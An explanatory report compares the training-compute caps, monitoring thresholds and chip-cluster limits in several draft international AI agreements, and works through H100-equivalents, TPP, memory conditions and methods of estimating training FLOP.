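# Chip and Training-Compute Limits in Draft International AI Agreements

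## The draft agreements and the quantities they limit

Researchers and campaign groups, not governments, have drafted international agreements under which states could jointly restrain the development of the most capable AI systems. Since 2023, several of these drafts have included numerical limits. They ban training an AI system with more than a set amount of computing, and they require an authority to license or monitor training above a lower amount. Most also require owners to register hardware above a certain amount before running it. No state has adopted any of the drafts, and the highest cap on training is a thousand times the lowest.

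### Chips, clusters and training runs

A modern AI model is essentially a very long list of numbers, called parameters, that determine how it turns an input into an output. Large models have hundreds of billions of parameters or more. A training run is the computation that finds them. The computer makes a prediction, measures the error, adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce it, and repeats this over a very large body of data. The first large run, called pre-training, gives the model its general abilities. Any later run on the same model, such as one that teaches it to follow instructions or work through problems in steps, is called post-training.

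Almost all of this work is multiplication and addition. AI chips are processors that do many of these operations at once, and the best-known kinds are NVIDIA's graphics processors and Google's TPUs. A cluster is a group of chips whose connections are fast enough for them to share one job. Training a frontier model takes thousands of chips.

FLOP and FLOP/s are easy to confuse. FLOP (floating-point operations) is the total number of arithmetic steps in a computation, while FLOP/s is the number of steps a chip or cluster performs each second. They are related in the same way as kilometres and kilometres per hour. A chip that runs at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, roughly the speed of NVIDIA's H100, a common data-centre chip, would need 10⁹ seconds, or almost 32 years, to complete 10²⁴ FLOP. A thousand of these chips, working together without loss, would run at 10¹⁸ FLOP/s and finish in under twelve days. Some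 authors write "FLOPs" for the total and "FLOPS" for the speed, sometimes in the same paper, which adds to the confusion.

The number 10²⁴ is a one followed by 24 zeros, and each increase of one in the exponent multiplies the quantity by ten. A cap of 10²⁷ FLOP therefore permits a thousand times as much training compute as a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP.

The usual argument for limiting computation, even though the worry is about what AI systems can do, is that inspectors can count hardware. In Chapter 8 of *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) argues that software crosses borders at no cost and anyone can alter it instantly, whereas large amounts of computing hardware are scarce, expensive and hard to make. He likens them to enriched uranium. The obvious alternative is to test models for dangerous abilities, but Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute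 Governance*, point out that such tests can find only the dangers that somebody thought to test for. A limit on computing also takes effect before the dangerous model exists. They concede that it is an indirect measure of risk, which is an important limitation because a count of operations does not show how well the developer used them.

Most of the proposals state some of their limits in FLOP, which measures the total computation in a training run, and others in FLOP/s, which measures the speed of the hardware. The limit on the total needs the hardware limit to support it, because inspectors can see a building full of chips but not the 10²⁴ operations the chips perform. If all large clusters are supervised, anyone breaking the rule has to use a small one, which may take years to complete a forbidden run.

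### The texts that name numbers

Two of the five texts are written as treaties that states could in principle sign. The older one is the Treaty on the Prohibition of Dangerous Artificial Intelligence, which Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil drafted in 2023. It has thirteen articles and sets two compute thresholds. States would prohibit all AI systems, civilian and military, above the Moratorium Threshold, initially 10²⁴ FLOP. Developers and users of systems above the Danger Threshold, initially 10²¹ FLOP, would have to show that they follow safeguards such as outside audits and risk assessments. The parties would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the thresholds. The treaty would enter into force after two ratifications.

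The 2023 treaty prohibits deploying, transferring, possessing and using any system above the threshold, as well as training one. According to MIRI's *Summary* of its own later draft, developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP by 2025, beginning with GPT-4. On a plain reading, the 2023 treaty would require its parties to ban all of them.

The second treaty text came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that has long warned that AI could cause human extinction. Its Technical Governance Team published the draft in November 2025 and later revised it. The full text is in an appendix to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025), where a commentary and a list of precedents follow each article. Superintelligence here means AI substantially smarter than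 humans at all cognitive tasks. The MIRI draft has fifteen articles and assumes a coalition led by the United States and China, whose governments would initially make up its Executive Council.

Article II of the MIRI draft contains four numbers:

- Training above 10²⁴ FLOP is prohibited.
- Post-training above 10²³ FLOP is prohibited. Any further training of a model that existed before the agreement counts as post-training.
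- Training above 10²² FLOP needs approval and monitoring.
- Any set of chips with more capacity than 16 H100s, a "covered chip cluster", must move into a monitored facility.

For training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer would have to hand over code, data and an estimate of the number of operations, and get consent from both American and Chinese inspectors on site. A technical body could pause the run at any point. Existing models could stay in use, a large practical difference from the 2023 treaty. The draft would also restrict research into more efficient training methods, because a FLOP limit alone would not prevent them.

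Scher and colleagues call these figures best guesses that need further study, and include them to make the draft concrete. They suggest that a real agreement might keep such details out of its main text, as the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did by leaving the details of inspection to separate arrangements with each country.

The other three texts are policy proposals that a state could not ratify as they stand. *A Narrow Path*, by Andrea Miotti and colleagues at the campaign group ControlAI, is a plan for keeping superintelligence from being built, and its recommendations include a treaty. *Keep the Future Human* is a book-length essay by Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute. The white paper by Al Ramiah and colleagues, subtitled "Building the Pause Button", is a volunteer research project with a co-author from the campaign group PauseAI. It surveys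 mechanisms for halting large training runs, such as chips that shut down after a set number of operations and registries of who owns which hardware.

Aguirre distinguishes developments that states must prohibit, which should be defined as crisply as possible, from powerful general systems that institutions must manage case by case. The numerical limits follow the same division. Training above a cap is forbidden, and management begins at a lower monitoring threshold. Not every proposal includes a prohibition. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) contains a plan for a conditional treaty, under which developers above a compute threshold would face mandatory audits and a network of AI safety institutes could pause their work if the risks proved unacceptable.

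The closest thing to a standard comparison is an appendix in *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), by Koopmanschap and Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory. It lists the limits in eight proposals that have concrete measures for verification or enforcement. Only four of the eight set any limits. The other four (by Wasil and colleagues, Harack and colleagues, Baker and colleagues, and Scher and Thiergart) cover how to verify an agreement and leave the number to the negotiators. That division of labour is sensible, but it means more has been written about how to check a limit than about where to set it.

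The table below is based on Koopmanschap and Barten's appendix, with the 2023 treaty added. The figures for *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human* are the ones they report.

| Text | Form | Training cap (FLOP) | Monitoring or licensing threshold (FLOP) | Hardware or speed limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti and Wasil treaty (2023) | Treaty text | 10²⁴ | 10²¹ | No number; states report "large concentrations" of advanced hardware |
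| *A Narrow Path* | Policy plan | 10²⁷ | 10²⁵ | Licence above 10¹⁷ FLOP/s; prohibition above 10¹⁹ FLOP/s |
| *Keep the Future Human* | Essay | 10²⁷ | 10²⁵ | Licence above 10¹⁸ FLOP/s; prohibition above 10²⁰ FLOP/s |
| "Building the Pause Button" | White paper | None fixed | 10²⁵, as an example | 10²⁰ FLOP/s, as an example |
| MIRI draft | Treaty text | 10²⁴; 10²³ for post-training | 10²² | Registration above 16 H100-equivalents, about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s |

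The row for the white paper by Al Ramiah and colleagues differs from the published comparison in "Building the Pause Button", where Koopmanschap and Barten list 10²⁵ FLOP as a strict limit, meaning one above which training is prohibited. Al Ramiah and colleagues want a halt above some threshold, but they mention 10²⁵ FLOP and 10²⁰ FLOP/s only as figures that regulatory proposals often cite, and crossing them brings "higher scrutiny". Koopmanschap is an author of both papers, so the stricter reading may well reflect what the group had in mind, but the white paper doesn't state it. Anyone who counts supporters of a 10²⁵ cap should probably leave the white paper out.

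The entries are not exactly comparable either. The 2023 treaty defines FLOP as operations on 32-bit numbers, while the MIRI draft counts 16-bit equivalents or the raw total, whichever is higher, so their caps of 10²⁴ are not quite the same. The duties in the middle column also differ. *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human* would require a licence, while the MIRI draft would require approval and continuous monitoring. *A Narrow Path* sets no figure for post-training. A developer would need a new licence after any modification that makes a model more capable, however little computing it took.

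Both treaty texts put the cap at 10²⁴ FLOP, well below what leading developers had already used by 2025, and the two policy proposals that fix a cap put it at 10²⁷. Proponents of the two caps disagree about whether to stop near the current frontier or go back behind it, and their reasons depend on how much danger they see in models of today's scale. The hardware limits are closer together. The licensing speed in *A Narrow Path* is only about six times the MIRI draft's registration threshold, and the one in *Keep the Future Human* is about sixty times.

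Both treaty texts also apply one fixed number to every party. Neither has a reference year or a timetable of reductions like those in the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on ozone-depleting substances.

### Political status in December 2026

No governments are negotiating any of these texts as a draft treaty. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the political will for their agreement did not exist, and that neither the United States nor China was worried enough about superintelligence to halt its development. They proposed reaching the agreement in stages. In the version that MIRI published in 2026, the two countries would first jointly promise not to use AI for purposes such as attacking critical infrastructure, and each would start tracking its own chips. Their senior officials would then begin regular contact, and the countries would give advance notice of major training runs. They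 would negotiate verifiable limits on training only after these steps.

Calls for some kind of limit have become much more common, including from inside the companies that a limit would bind. In July 2026 more than a thousand employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The request, as quoted in *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), contains no number. Lifland and colleagues, who work at the forecasting group AI Futures Project, take "pacing" to mean controlling when AI above a specified level of capability is created, so the quantity they would limit is capability rather than FLOP.

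In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, the lawyers Martin and Kelly (2026) argue that states can constrain frontier AI development and deployment in ways that can be verified and independently audited.

The most prominent recent call for limits came in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, in which chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman asked for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. As Constantin (2026) summarises the plan in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, AI companies would agree on a series of capability thresholds and would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve. Altman and Brockman do not say where the first threshold should lie, who would check compliance or what would happen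 to a company that ignored it. The MIRI draft is far more specific on all three points.

The unit OpenAI has in mind is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Eight days before the essay, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that developers compare models by perplexity and base shared safety standards on it. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is on average as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options, so a lower score is better.

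A developer who finds a more efficient training method can build a stronger model while staying under a FLOP cap, but a perplexity limit would capture the improvement. Perplexity is harder to assess in advance. An inspector can estimate the FLOP of a planned run from the number of chips and the days booked, but can only forecast a new model's perplexity until training is under way. Companies would also have to agree on a common test text, because scores on different texts are not comparable.

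## The H100-equivalent as a common unit for AI chips

An inspector who counts chips needs a way to add up different kinds. NVIDIA alone sells data-centre chips whose speeds differ by a factor of more than ten, and Google, AMD and Huawei make their own designs. The MIRI draft converts all of them into H100-equivalents and sets its registration threshold at 16. The other drafts state their hardware limits in FLOP/s, so H100-equivalents are also convenient for comparing the drafts.

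### The definition

In Article II, Scher and colleagues set one H100-equivalent equal to the speed of one NVIDIA H100 SXM, which is 989 TFLOP/s in FP16. A TFLOP/s is a trillion operations per second, FP16 is a format that stores each number in 16 bits (binary digits), and SXM is the version of the chip that large servers use. They also express the unit as a Total Processing Performance (TPP) of 15,824, from this formula:

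TPP = 2 × non-sparse MacTOPS × bit length of the multiply input

MacTOPS are trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second. An AI model spends most of its time multiplying inputs by parameters and adding the results to a running total, and a chip does each multiplication and addition in one step. Manufacturers' data sheets count that step as two operations, so the formula includes a factor of 2. An H100 performs 494.5 MacTOPS in FP16. Doubling that gives 989, and multiplying by 16 bits gives 15,824.

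"Non-sparse" performance excludes the speedup a chip gets from skipping multiplications by zero. NVIDIA's recent chips can run up to twice as fast this way if a developer arranges for half of a model's parameters to be zero in a fixed pattern. Most training runs cannot use this speedup, but NVIDIA often advertises the faster figure, so it is easy to use the wrong number. *Memory-Bound Inference*, a set of technical notes on chip performance, gives the H100's FP16 performance as 1,979 TFLOP/s, which includes the speedup. With that figure, the formula gives a TPP of 31,664, and every H100 would count as two H100-equivalents.

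The number 15,824 has two meanings in the draft, which are easy to confuse. It is the TPP of one H100 (989 TFLOP/s × 16 bits) and also the speed in TFLOP/s of a cluster at the threshold (989 TFLOP/s × 16 chips). The TPP of that cluster is 253,184.

The draft also has a small rounding problem. Half of 1,979 is 989.5, and sixteen chips at that speed have a combined TPP of 253,312, slightly above the threshold. Read literally, the draft would therefore cover two standard eight-chip H100 servers, which were evidently meant to fall just inside the limit. The version on If Anyone Builds It, the companion website to a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, avoids the problem by using 990 TFLOP/s and a TPP of 15,840, and negotiators would presumably round up too.

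Scher and colleagues give two reasons for the unit. First, they consider the speed at which a chip performs operations the most relevant way to compare designs, and think other features that affect training, such as memory, matter less. Second, the H100 is a familiar yardstick with precedents. The chip was common when they wrote. According to the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented clusters in December 2025 mainly used chips from the H100's generation, Hopper. The next generation, Blackwell, already supplied almost twice as much installed computing capacity, but the unit will remain usable even after H100s are retired because its value is fixed at 989 TFLOP/s.

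Using a unit of speed also means the drafters don't have to define "AI chip". No clear line separates AI chips from other advanced chips, so Scher and colleagues rely on the total capacity of a cluster that could train or run AI, whatever the manufacturers call its chips.

### TPP in the American export rules

US export controls have used a unit of computer speed for decades, and officials have had to replace it more than once. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) replaced Composite Theoretical Performance with Adjusted Peak Performance. The bureau, which writes the rules within the Commerce Department, was carrying out a decision of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinate their controls on arms and sensitive technology. Adjusted Peak Performance covers only operations on numbers of 64 bits or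 more, which suited the scientific simulations that worried governments at the time. AI chips do nearly all their work on numbers of 16 bits or fewer, which the measure does not count.

In October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security first restricted AI chips that reached its limits on both arithmetic speed and the speed of links to other chips. NVIDIA responded with the A800 and H800, versions for the Chinese market that kept the arithmetic speed but had slower links. The bureau's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) closed this gap a year later. As Squire Patton Boggs' *Semiconductor and Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023) explains, the new rule removed the link-speed test and restricted any chip that exceeded the limit on either of two other measures.

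The US export rule used two measures of a chip, TPP and performance density. TPP replaced an earlier measure that multiplied bits by operations, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting China's Acquisition of Semiconductor Equipment* (2023). Performance density is a chip's TPP divided by its area in square millimetres. Without it, a company could have escaped the rule by selling several small chips in place of one large one. The main TPP limit is 4,800, or about 0.3 H100-equivalents.

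These rules use TPP to decide which chip models need an export licence. The MIRI draft instead uses it to add up all the chips in a cluster. The draft does not need performance density, because ten small chips count the same as one large chip with the same total TPP. But it inherits the weaknesses of a measure that officials designed to judge chips one at a time, and chip makers have already had several years to design around that measure.

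### Converting the draft's examples

The draft lists several examples of covered chip clusters without showing the arithmetic. With the manufacturers' ratings, it goes as follows.

A GB200 NVL72 is a cabinet in which NVIDIA connects 72 Blackwell chips so closely that they can work almost as one. NVIDIA rates it at 360,000 TFLOP/s in 16-bit formats with sparsity. Without sparsity, the figure is half that, 180,000, and dividing by the H100's 989 gives 182 H100-equivalents. The B200, the version of the chip sold separately, provides a check. SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference* lists it at 9,000 TFLOP/s in a 4-bit format without sparsity. Multiplying by 4 bits gives a TPP of 36,000, or 2.3 H100-equivalents, so 72 B200s would come to 164. The cabinet's total is higher because its chips run somewhat faster than the B200.

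Three eight-chip H100 servers in one building make 24 H100-equivalents. The example probably has three servers because two would make exactly 16, and the draft covers only clusters above 16.

Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, which competes with the NVIDIA cabinet, contains 384 Ascend 910C chips. Published ratings for the 910C range from about 752 to 780 TFLOP/s in 16-bit formats, so the system is equivalent to between 292 and 303 H100s. It outperforms the NVIDIA cabinet by using more than five times as many chips.

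Google rates its TPU v6e at 918 TFLOP/s. A pod of 32 therefore reaches 29,376 TFLOP/s, or 29.7 H100-equivalents.

All four are well above the threshold, so small errors in the ratings would not change the result. The same division converts the limits in the other drafts, again using the figures that Koopmanschap and Barten report:

| Limit | FLOP/s | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft, registration | 1.58 × 10¹⁶ | 16 |
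| *A Narrow Path*, licence | 10¹⁷ | 101 |
| *Keep the Future Human*, licence | 10¹⁸ | 1,011 |
| *A Narrow Path*, prohibition | 10¹⁹ | 10,111 |
| *Keep the Future Human*, prohibition | 10²⁰ | 101,112 |
| "Building the Pause Button", example | 10²⁰ | 101,112 |

*A Narrow Path* would require a licence for a cluster of 13 standard H100 servers, while *Keep the Future Human* would require a licence for a cluster of about 127. A single GB200 NVL72 cabinet would need a licence under *A Narrow Path* but not under *Keep the Future Human*.

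The highest figure in the table has already appeared in American policy. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 set reporting requirements for clusters that exceeded both 10²⁰ operations per second and 100 Gbit/s of networking (Ansari, 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*). Its computing threshold was more than 6,000 times the MIRI draft's. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

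These conversions assume 16-bit operations. The same chip can usually perform twice as many 8-bit operations per second and four times as many 4-bit ones. If an owner had to count operations in the fastest 4-bit format, a cluster of B200s would reach 10¹⁷ FLOP/s with 12 chips, or about 27 H100-equivalents. A limit written in FLOP/s needs to name a format, because otherwise the number of chips it allows can vary by a factor of four.

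### The memory test

Speed alone can be a poor guide to what a cluster can do, because training also requires memory to hold the model's parameters and intermediate results. A model that does not fit in one chip's memory has to be split across several chips, and a model that does not fit in the whole cluster's memory will train very slowly, if at all.

The revised MIRI draft has a memory condition that the version on the If Anyone Builds It website lacks. It covers any cluster that exceeds 16 H100s in either computing speed or memory. Each H100 has 80 GB, so the memory limit is 1,280 GB. Scher and colleagues say the condition is meant to prevent illicit distributed training, in which a group divides a forbidden run among many sites that each stay below the registration threshold.

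They do not explain the mechanism there, but the memory at each site probably limits the size of the model. Sites connected over the ordinary internet cannot easily share one copy of a model, because training would require them to exchange huge amounts of data at every step. It is simpler for each site to hold a complete copy and exchange updates occasionally, but then the model must fit in each site's memory. A common training method needs about 16 bytes per parameter, for the parameter itself, its latest correction and running averages of earlier corrections. At that rate, 1,280 GB can hold at most 80 billion parameters, and somewhat fewer in practice. Compression and clever scheduling could raise this limit, so the condition makes distributed training harder but does not rule it out.

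The H20 shows why the condition matters. NVIDIA designed it for China after the 2023 export rule, which restricted chips by TPP and performance density but not memory. The company cut the arithmetic speed to 148 TFLOP/s, for a TPP of 2,368, and fitted 96 GB of memory, more than the H100 has. By speed, an H20 is worth 0.15 H100-equivalents. Exceeding the speed limit takes 107 H20s (107 × 148 = 15,836 TFLOP/s), but exceeding the memory limit takes only 14 (14 × 96 = 1,344 GB).

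The website's version of the draft would allow someone to keep 106 H20s in an unregistered room, while the revised draft would allow 13. Together, the 106 chips would have more than 10,000 GB of memory, enough to hold a model of over 600 billion parameters during training.

The table below applies both conditions to six chips. The figures for the H200 and AMD's MI325X come from Introl's *BIS Reverses Course*, those for the B200 from SemiAnalysis, and those for the TPU v6e and H20 from their makers' ratings. The table uses exactly 989 TFLOP/s for both the H100 and H200.

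| Chip | 16-bit speed (TFLOP/s) | Memory (GB) | Chips needed to exceed the speed limit | Chips needed to exceed the memory limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 989 | 80 | 17 | 17 |
| H200 | 989 | 141 | 17 | 10 |
| MI325X | 1,300 | 256 | 13 | 6 |
| B200 | 2,250 | 180 | 8 | 8 |
| TPU v6e | 918 | 32 | 18 | 41 |
| H20 | 148 | 96 | 107 | 14 |

The H200, MI325X and H20 reach the memory limit before the speed limit. An ordinary eight-chip MI325X server has the speed of 10.5 H100s, well within the speed limit, but its 2,048 GB of memory would make it a covered chip cluster. An owner who replaced two H100 servers with machines that were no faster could therefore have to move the new ones to a monitored facility.

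The memory condition may also cover machines it was not meant for. In 2025 Apple sold a desktop computer, the Mac Studio, with up to 512 GB of memory shared by its processor and graphics unit. Three of them in one place have 1,536 GB and cost less than $30,000, while Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100s cost $500,000. The Macs are far too slow for any serious training run, but the condition could cover them if shared memory counts as "accelerator memory", which the draft does not define. Exempting machines below a minimum speed would solve this.

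### Memory bandwidth and links between chips

Neither condition includes memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read its memory. Bandwidth matters most when a model generates text, because the chip has to read all the parameters it uses for every new token (a short piece of text). *Memory-Bound Inference* works through an example with a 7-billion-parameter model that takes up 14 GB. An H100 reads 3,350 GB per second, so it needs 4.2 milliseconds to read the model once and can produce at most about 238 tokens per second for a single user, while its arithmetic units are almost idle. The H20 reads about 4,000 GB per second, so it should be faster than the H100 on this task, even though it has less than a sixth of the arithmetic speed.

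Serving many users together narrows the gap, since the chip can read each parameter once and apply it to all their requests. The effect is still large in practice. The H100 and H200 have the same arithmetic speed and each count as one H100-equivalent, but the H200 has more and faster memory. Wing's *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win* reports that the H200 generates up to 1.9 times as much text as the H100 with one widely used 70-billion-parameter model.

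American officials have met the same difficulty, and the Bureau of Industry and Security, which created TPP, no longer relies on it alone. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (January 2026) opened the way for some exports to China that the bureau had previously presumed it would refuse. To qualify, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB per second. The bureau gives the H200 and MI325X as examples. A new American tariff on advanced chips also combines the two measures, according to JD Supra's *A Mixed Bag of Chips*. One tariff category covers TPP between 14,000 and 17,500, which includes both the H100 and the H200, so officials need the bandwidth figure to tell them apart.

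The MIRI draft may need a bandwidth limit less than this suggests, because its memory limit also restricts bandwidth. Most AI chips use stacks of high-bandwidth memory, and each stack adds both capacity and bandwidth. Sixteen H100s can read about 54,000 GB per second in total. The 106 H20s that the speed limit alone would allow could read 424,000 GB per second, almost eight times as much, while the 13 allowed under the memory limit could read about 52,000. Seven B200s can read 56,000. For these chips, the two limits together keep bandwidth close to that of 16 H100s, though nobody seems to have designed them to do so.

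That link does not hold for chips built differently. *The case for more fine-grained tracking of compute for AI* points out that companies such as Groq and Cerebras put memory directly on the processor, where it is small and extremely fast. A cluster of such chips could generate text very quickly while staying far below 1,280 GB, so only the speed limit would apply to it. The same article argues that comparing FLOP/s across unlike designs means comparing different units of work, because some chips do more computation for each piece of data they fetch. This objection to counting operations seems overstated, since a multiplication gives the same result on any chip. But chips differ in how much of their rated speed they can achieve in practice, and the H100-equivalent ignores that difference.

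The H100-equivalent also omits the speed of links between chips. The draft uses link speed only to decide which chips belong together. Chips in different places count as one cluster if the connections between them exceed 25 Gbit/s in total, or if their owner networks them to work on the same job. Faster links within a cluster don't raise its total. Yet a large model runs across many chips that must constantly exchange results, and slow links leave them idle. A standard H100 server connects eight chips at full speed, while a GB200 NVL72 connects 72.

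*InferenceX v2* (Patel, Quilici and Shan, 2026) tested several generations of chips on running large models. *The State of Scaling LLM Inference (NV vs. AMD)* (2026) summarizes the results, reporting that Blackwell cabinets achieved up to 100 times the performance of a strong H100 baseline and crediting the links between the chips. If the comparison is per chip, as is usual in that benchmark, a chip that counts as about 2.5 H100-equivalents did the work of up to 100 H100s. That is the best case, and part of the gain came from lower-precision arithmetic. Still, the H100-equivalent could understate a chip's performance on this important task by a factor of up to 40, so the unit needs to be used with some care.

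The same gap appears in industry-wide figures. Li estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew by a factor of 4.6 in one year, while its capacity for 8-bit operations grew by a factor of only 2.6 (*AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*). Epoch AI, the research group where Li works, now compares chips with an index based on memory and communication between chips as well as FLOP/s. Li (2026) introduced the index in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*.

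For a treaty that aims to cap pre-training, Scher and colleagues are probably right to put arithmetic speed first. Pre-training processes data in huge batches, so it uses each parameter many times after reading it, and arithmetic speed usually limits how fast it runs. Their reasoning is weaker for post-training by trial and error, where a model generates large numbers of attempted answers and learns from the successful ones. Much of that work is text generation, which depends heavily on memory bandwidth and the links between chips.

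### Low-precision arithmetic

TPP handles differences in number format fairly well. A chip can do more operations per second on numbers with fewer bits, but TPP multiplies speed by bit length, which cancels the gain. Without sparsity, an H100 performs about 1,979 trillion operations per second in an 8-bit format and 989 trillion in a 16-bit format, and 1,979 × 8 is almost the same as 989 × 16. A manufacturer therefore cannot change a chip's rating by quoting a different format, as long as the speed doubles each time the number of bits halves.

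Some recent chips do not follow that pattern. NVIDIA's B300, a later Blackwell chip, performs about 2,500 TFLOP/s in 16-bit formats and 15,000 in a 4-bit format, a sixfold increase where the pattern predicts a fourfold one. Its TPP is therefore 40,000 at 16 bits, or 2.5 H100s, and 60,000 at 4 bits, or 3.8 H100s. Under the speed limit alone, a room could hold six B300s without registration using the 16-bit figure but only four using the 4-bit figure. The memory limit would allow no more than four anyway, because each B300 has 288 GB, but for a similar chip with less memory, the choice of format would determine how many a room could hold. The American export rules avoid this ambiguity by using the highest value. The MIRI draft adds up each chip's TPP without specifying a format, and it should adopt the American rule.

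The same TPP can also correspond to different FLOP counts. Sixteen H100s perform twice as many operations per second in an 8-bit format as in a 16-bit one, so the time they need to reach a FLOP cap depends on how inspectors count operations at different precisions.

### Adding up hours on different chips

The registration threshold applies to owned hardware, whether or not it is running. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) applies the same unit to what companies do with their hardware. The proposal, which the AI Futures Project published in November 2026, would have AI companies regularly disclose how they divide their computing between research that makes models more capable and everything else, such as serving customers. In their illustration, a company that agrees to slow down cuts the share for capabilities research from 66% to 20%.

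Each company would log the chip type and the number of GPU-hours (chips multiplied by hours of use) for every job. Because chips differ in speed, the company would then convert these hours into a common metric, and Dean and Larsen suggest H100-equivalents. The result, like FLOP, is an amount of computing. One H100-equivalent running at full rated speed performs about 3.6 × 10¹⁸ operations in an hour, so a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP would take about 281,000 such hours.

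The main difference from the MIRI draft is who sets the conversion ratios. The draft fixes them in advance by formula, while Dean and Larsen would have each company publish the ratios it used and an outside auditor verify the disclosure. Companies could then take account of memory and links, but they could also cheat. Suppose that in one fortnight a company logs 100,000 hours on GB200 chips for research and 250,000 hours on H100s for serving customers. If a GB200 counts as 2.5 H100s, research takes up 50% of the total. If the company can justify a ratio of 1.5, the share falls to 37.5% without any change in its data centres.

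That swing is about twice the roughly 6% error that Dean and Larsen think robust auditing could achieve, so auditors would have to check the ratios as carefully as the logs. Companies could not dispute a formula like TPP, although it is a cruder measure.

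## Counting the operations in a training run

A chip register shows how fast a cluster can work. To enforce a cap on training, inspectors also need the total number of operations in a given run. Developers estimate that total either from the model and its training data or from the chips and the hours they ran. The total also depends on which operations the rules count, and the two treaty texts have different rules.

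### Estimating from the model

The usual estimate comes from a short formula:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) derives the factor of 6 from the steps of training. To make a prediction, the model multiplies an input by each parameter and adds the result to a running total, which takes two operations per parameter. The backward pass then calculates how much each parameter contributed to the error, which takes about four more.

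"Active" parameters are those the model uses for a given token. DeepSeek-V3, released by the Chinese company DeepSeek in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but sends each token through only 37 billion of them. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the formula gives:

6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Scher and colleagues round this to 3 × 10²⁴. Using all 671 billion parameters by mistake would give 6 × 10²⁵, about 18 times too high.

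Because the formula multiplies size by data, training a small model can take a lot of computing. In its guidelines on the EU's AI Act, the European Commission (2025) describes a model with only 600 million parameters that was trained on 36 trillion tokens. That comes to 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP, thirteen times the level at which the MIRI draft requires approval.

The formula leaves out the operations that compare each token with the others in the same text, and these operations increase with the length of the text. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues put the simple estimate at 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP and a detailed one at 4.06 × 10²⁵, a difference of about 6%. The gap would be larger for a model trained mainly on very long documents.

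### Estimating from the hardware

The other method starts from the chips:

training FLOP ≈ number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of the chips' rated speed that they achieve. For language models it is typically between 20% and 60%, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for earlier steps to finish. In another of the European Commission's examples, a developer used H100s for 370,000 chip-hours. At 989 TFLOP/s and an assumed utilisation of 50%, that is about 6.6 × 10²³ FLOP.

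Erben and colleagues compared the two methods on 23 models and found that the results differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. This difference is small enough for most research, but it could determine whether a run is legal. A run of 8 × 10²³ FLOP by one method could be 1.1 × 10²⁴ by the other, which is above a cap of 10²⁴. Erben and colleagues suggest that developers report both figures and that regulators use the geometric mean.

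Each estimate is a check on the other only if utilisation is measured on the chips. Developers often calculate utilisation by dividing the number of operations the first formula predicts by the number the chips could have done at full speed. If they put that figure into the hardware formula, they get the first estimate back.

Outsiders can obtain hardware figures more easily than model or dataset sizes, because companies guard the number of chips they rent less closely. An inspector may not need to know what the chips were doing. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) points out that no single job can use more computing than the customer's total at the data centre. A customer who rented 1,000 H100s for five days, for example, could have performed at most about 8.6 × 10²³ operations in an 8-bit format, even at full speed.

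Some uncertainty in the count will remain. The European Commission accepts estimates accurate to within 30%, which is reasonable for a threshold that triggers reporting and safety duties. Under a prohibition, the same tolerance would let a developer declare 10²⁴ FLOP and use 1.3 × 10²⁴. A treaty would do better to require that the top of the estimated range stay below the cap.

### Operations at different precisions

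The 2023 treaty counts 32-bit operations and the MIRI draft counts 16-bit equivalents or raw operations, but neither gives a formula for converting between formats. The natural formula weights each operation by its bit length, as TPP does, so one 32-bit operation equals two 16-bit operations or four 8-bit operations.

Suppose a developer repeats DeepSeek-V3's pre-training and performs every operation in an 8-bit format. The run has 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, but the count varies with the rule:

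| Rule | Count (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| 16-bit equivalents only | 1.6 × 10²⁴ |
| MIRI draft: the higher of 16-bit equivalents and total operations | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| 2023 treaty, with conversion to 32-bit operations | 0.8 × 10²⁴ |
| 2023 treaty, read literally | 0 |

Both caps are nominally 10²⁴ FLOP, but this run is more than three times the limit in the MIRI draft and within the limit in the 2023 treaty. Read literally, the 2023 treaty would not count 8-bit operations at all, which its drafters almost certainly did not intend.

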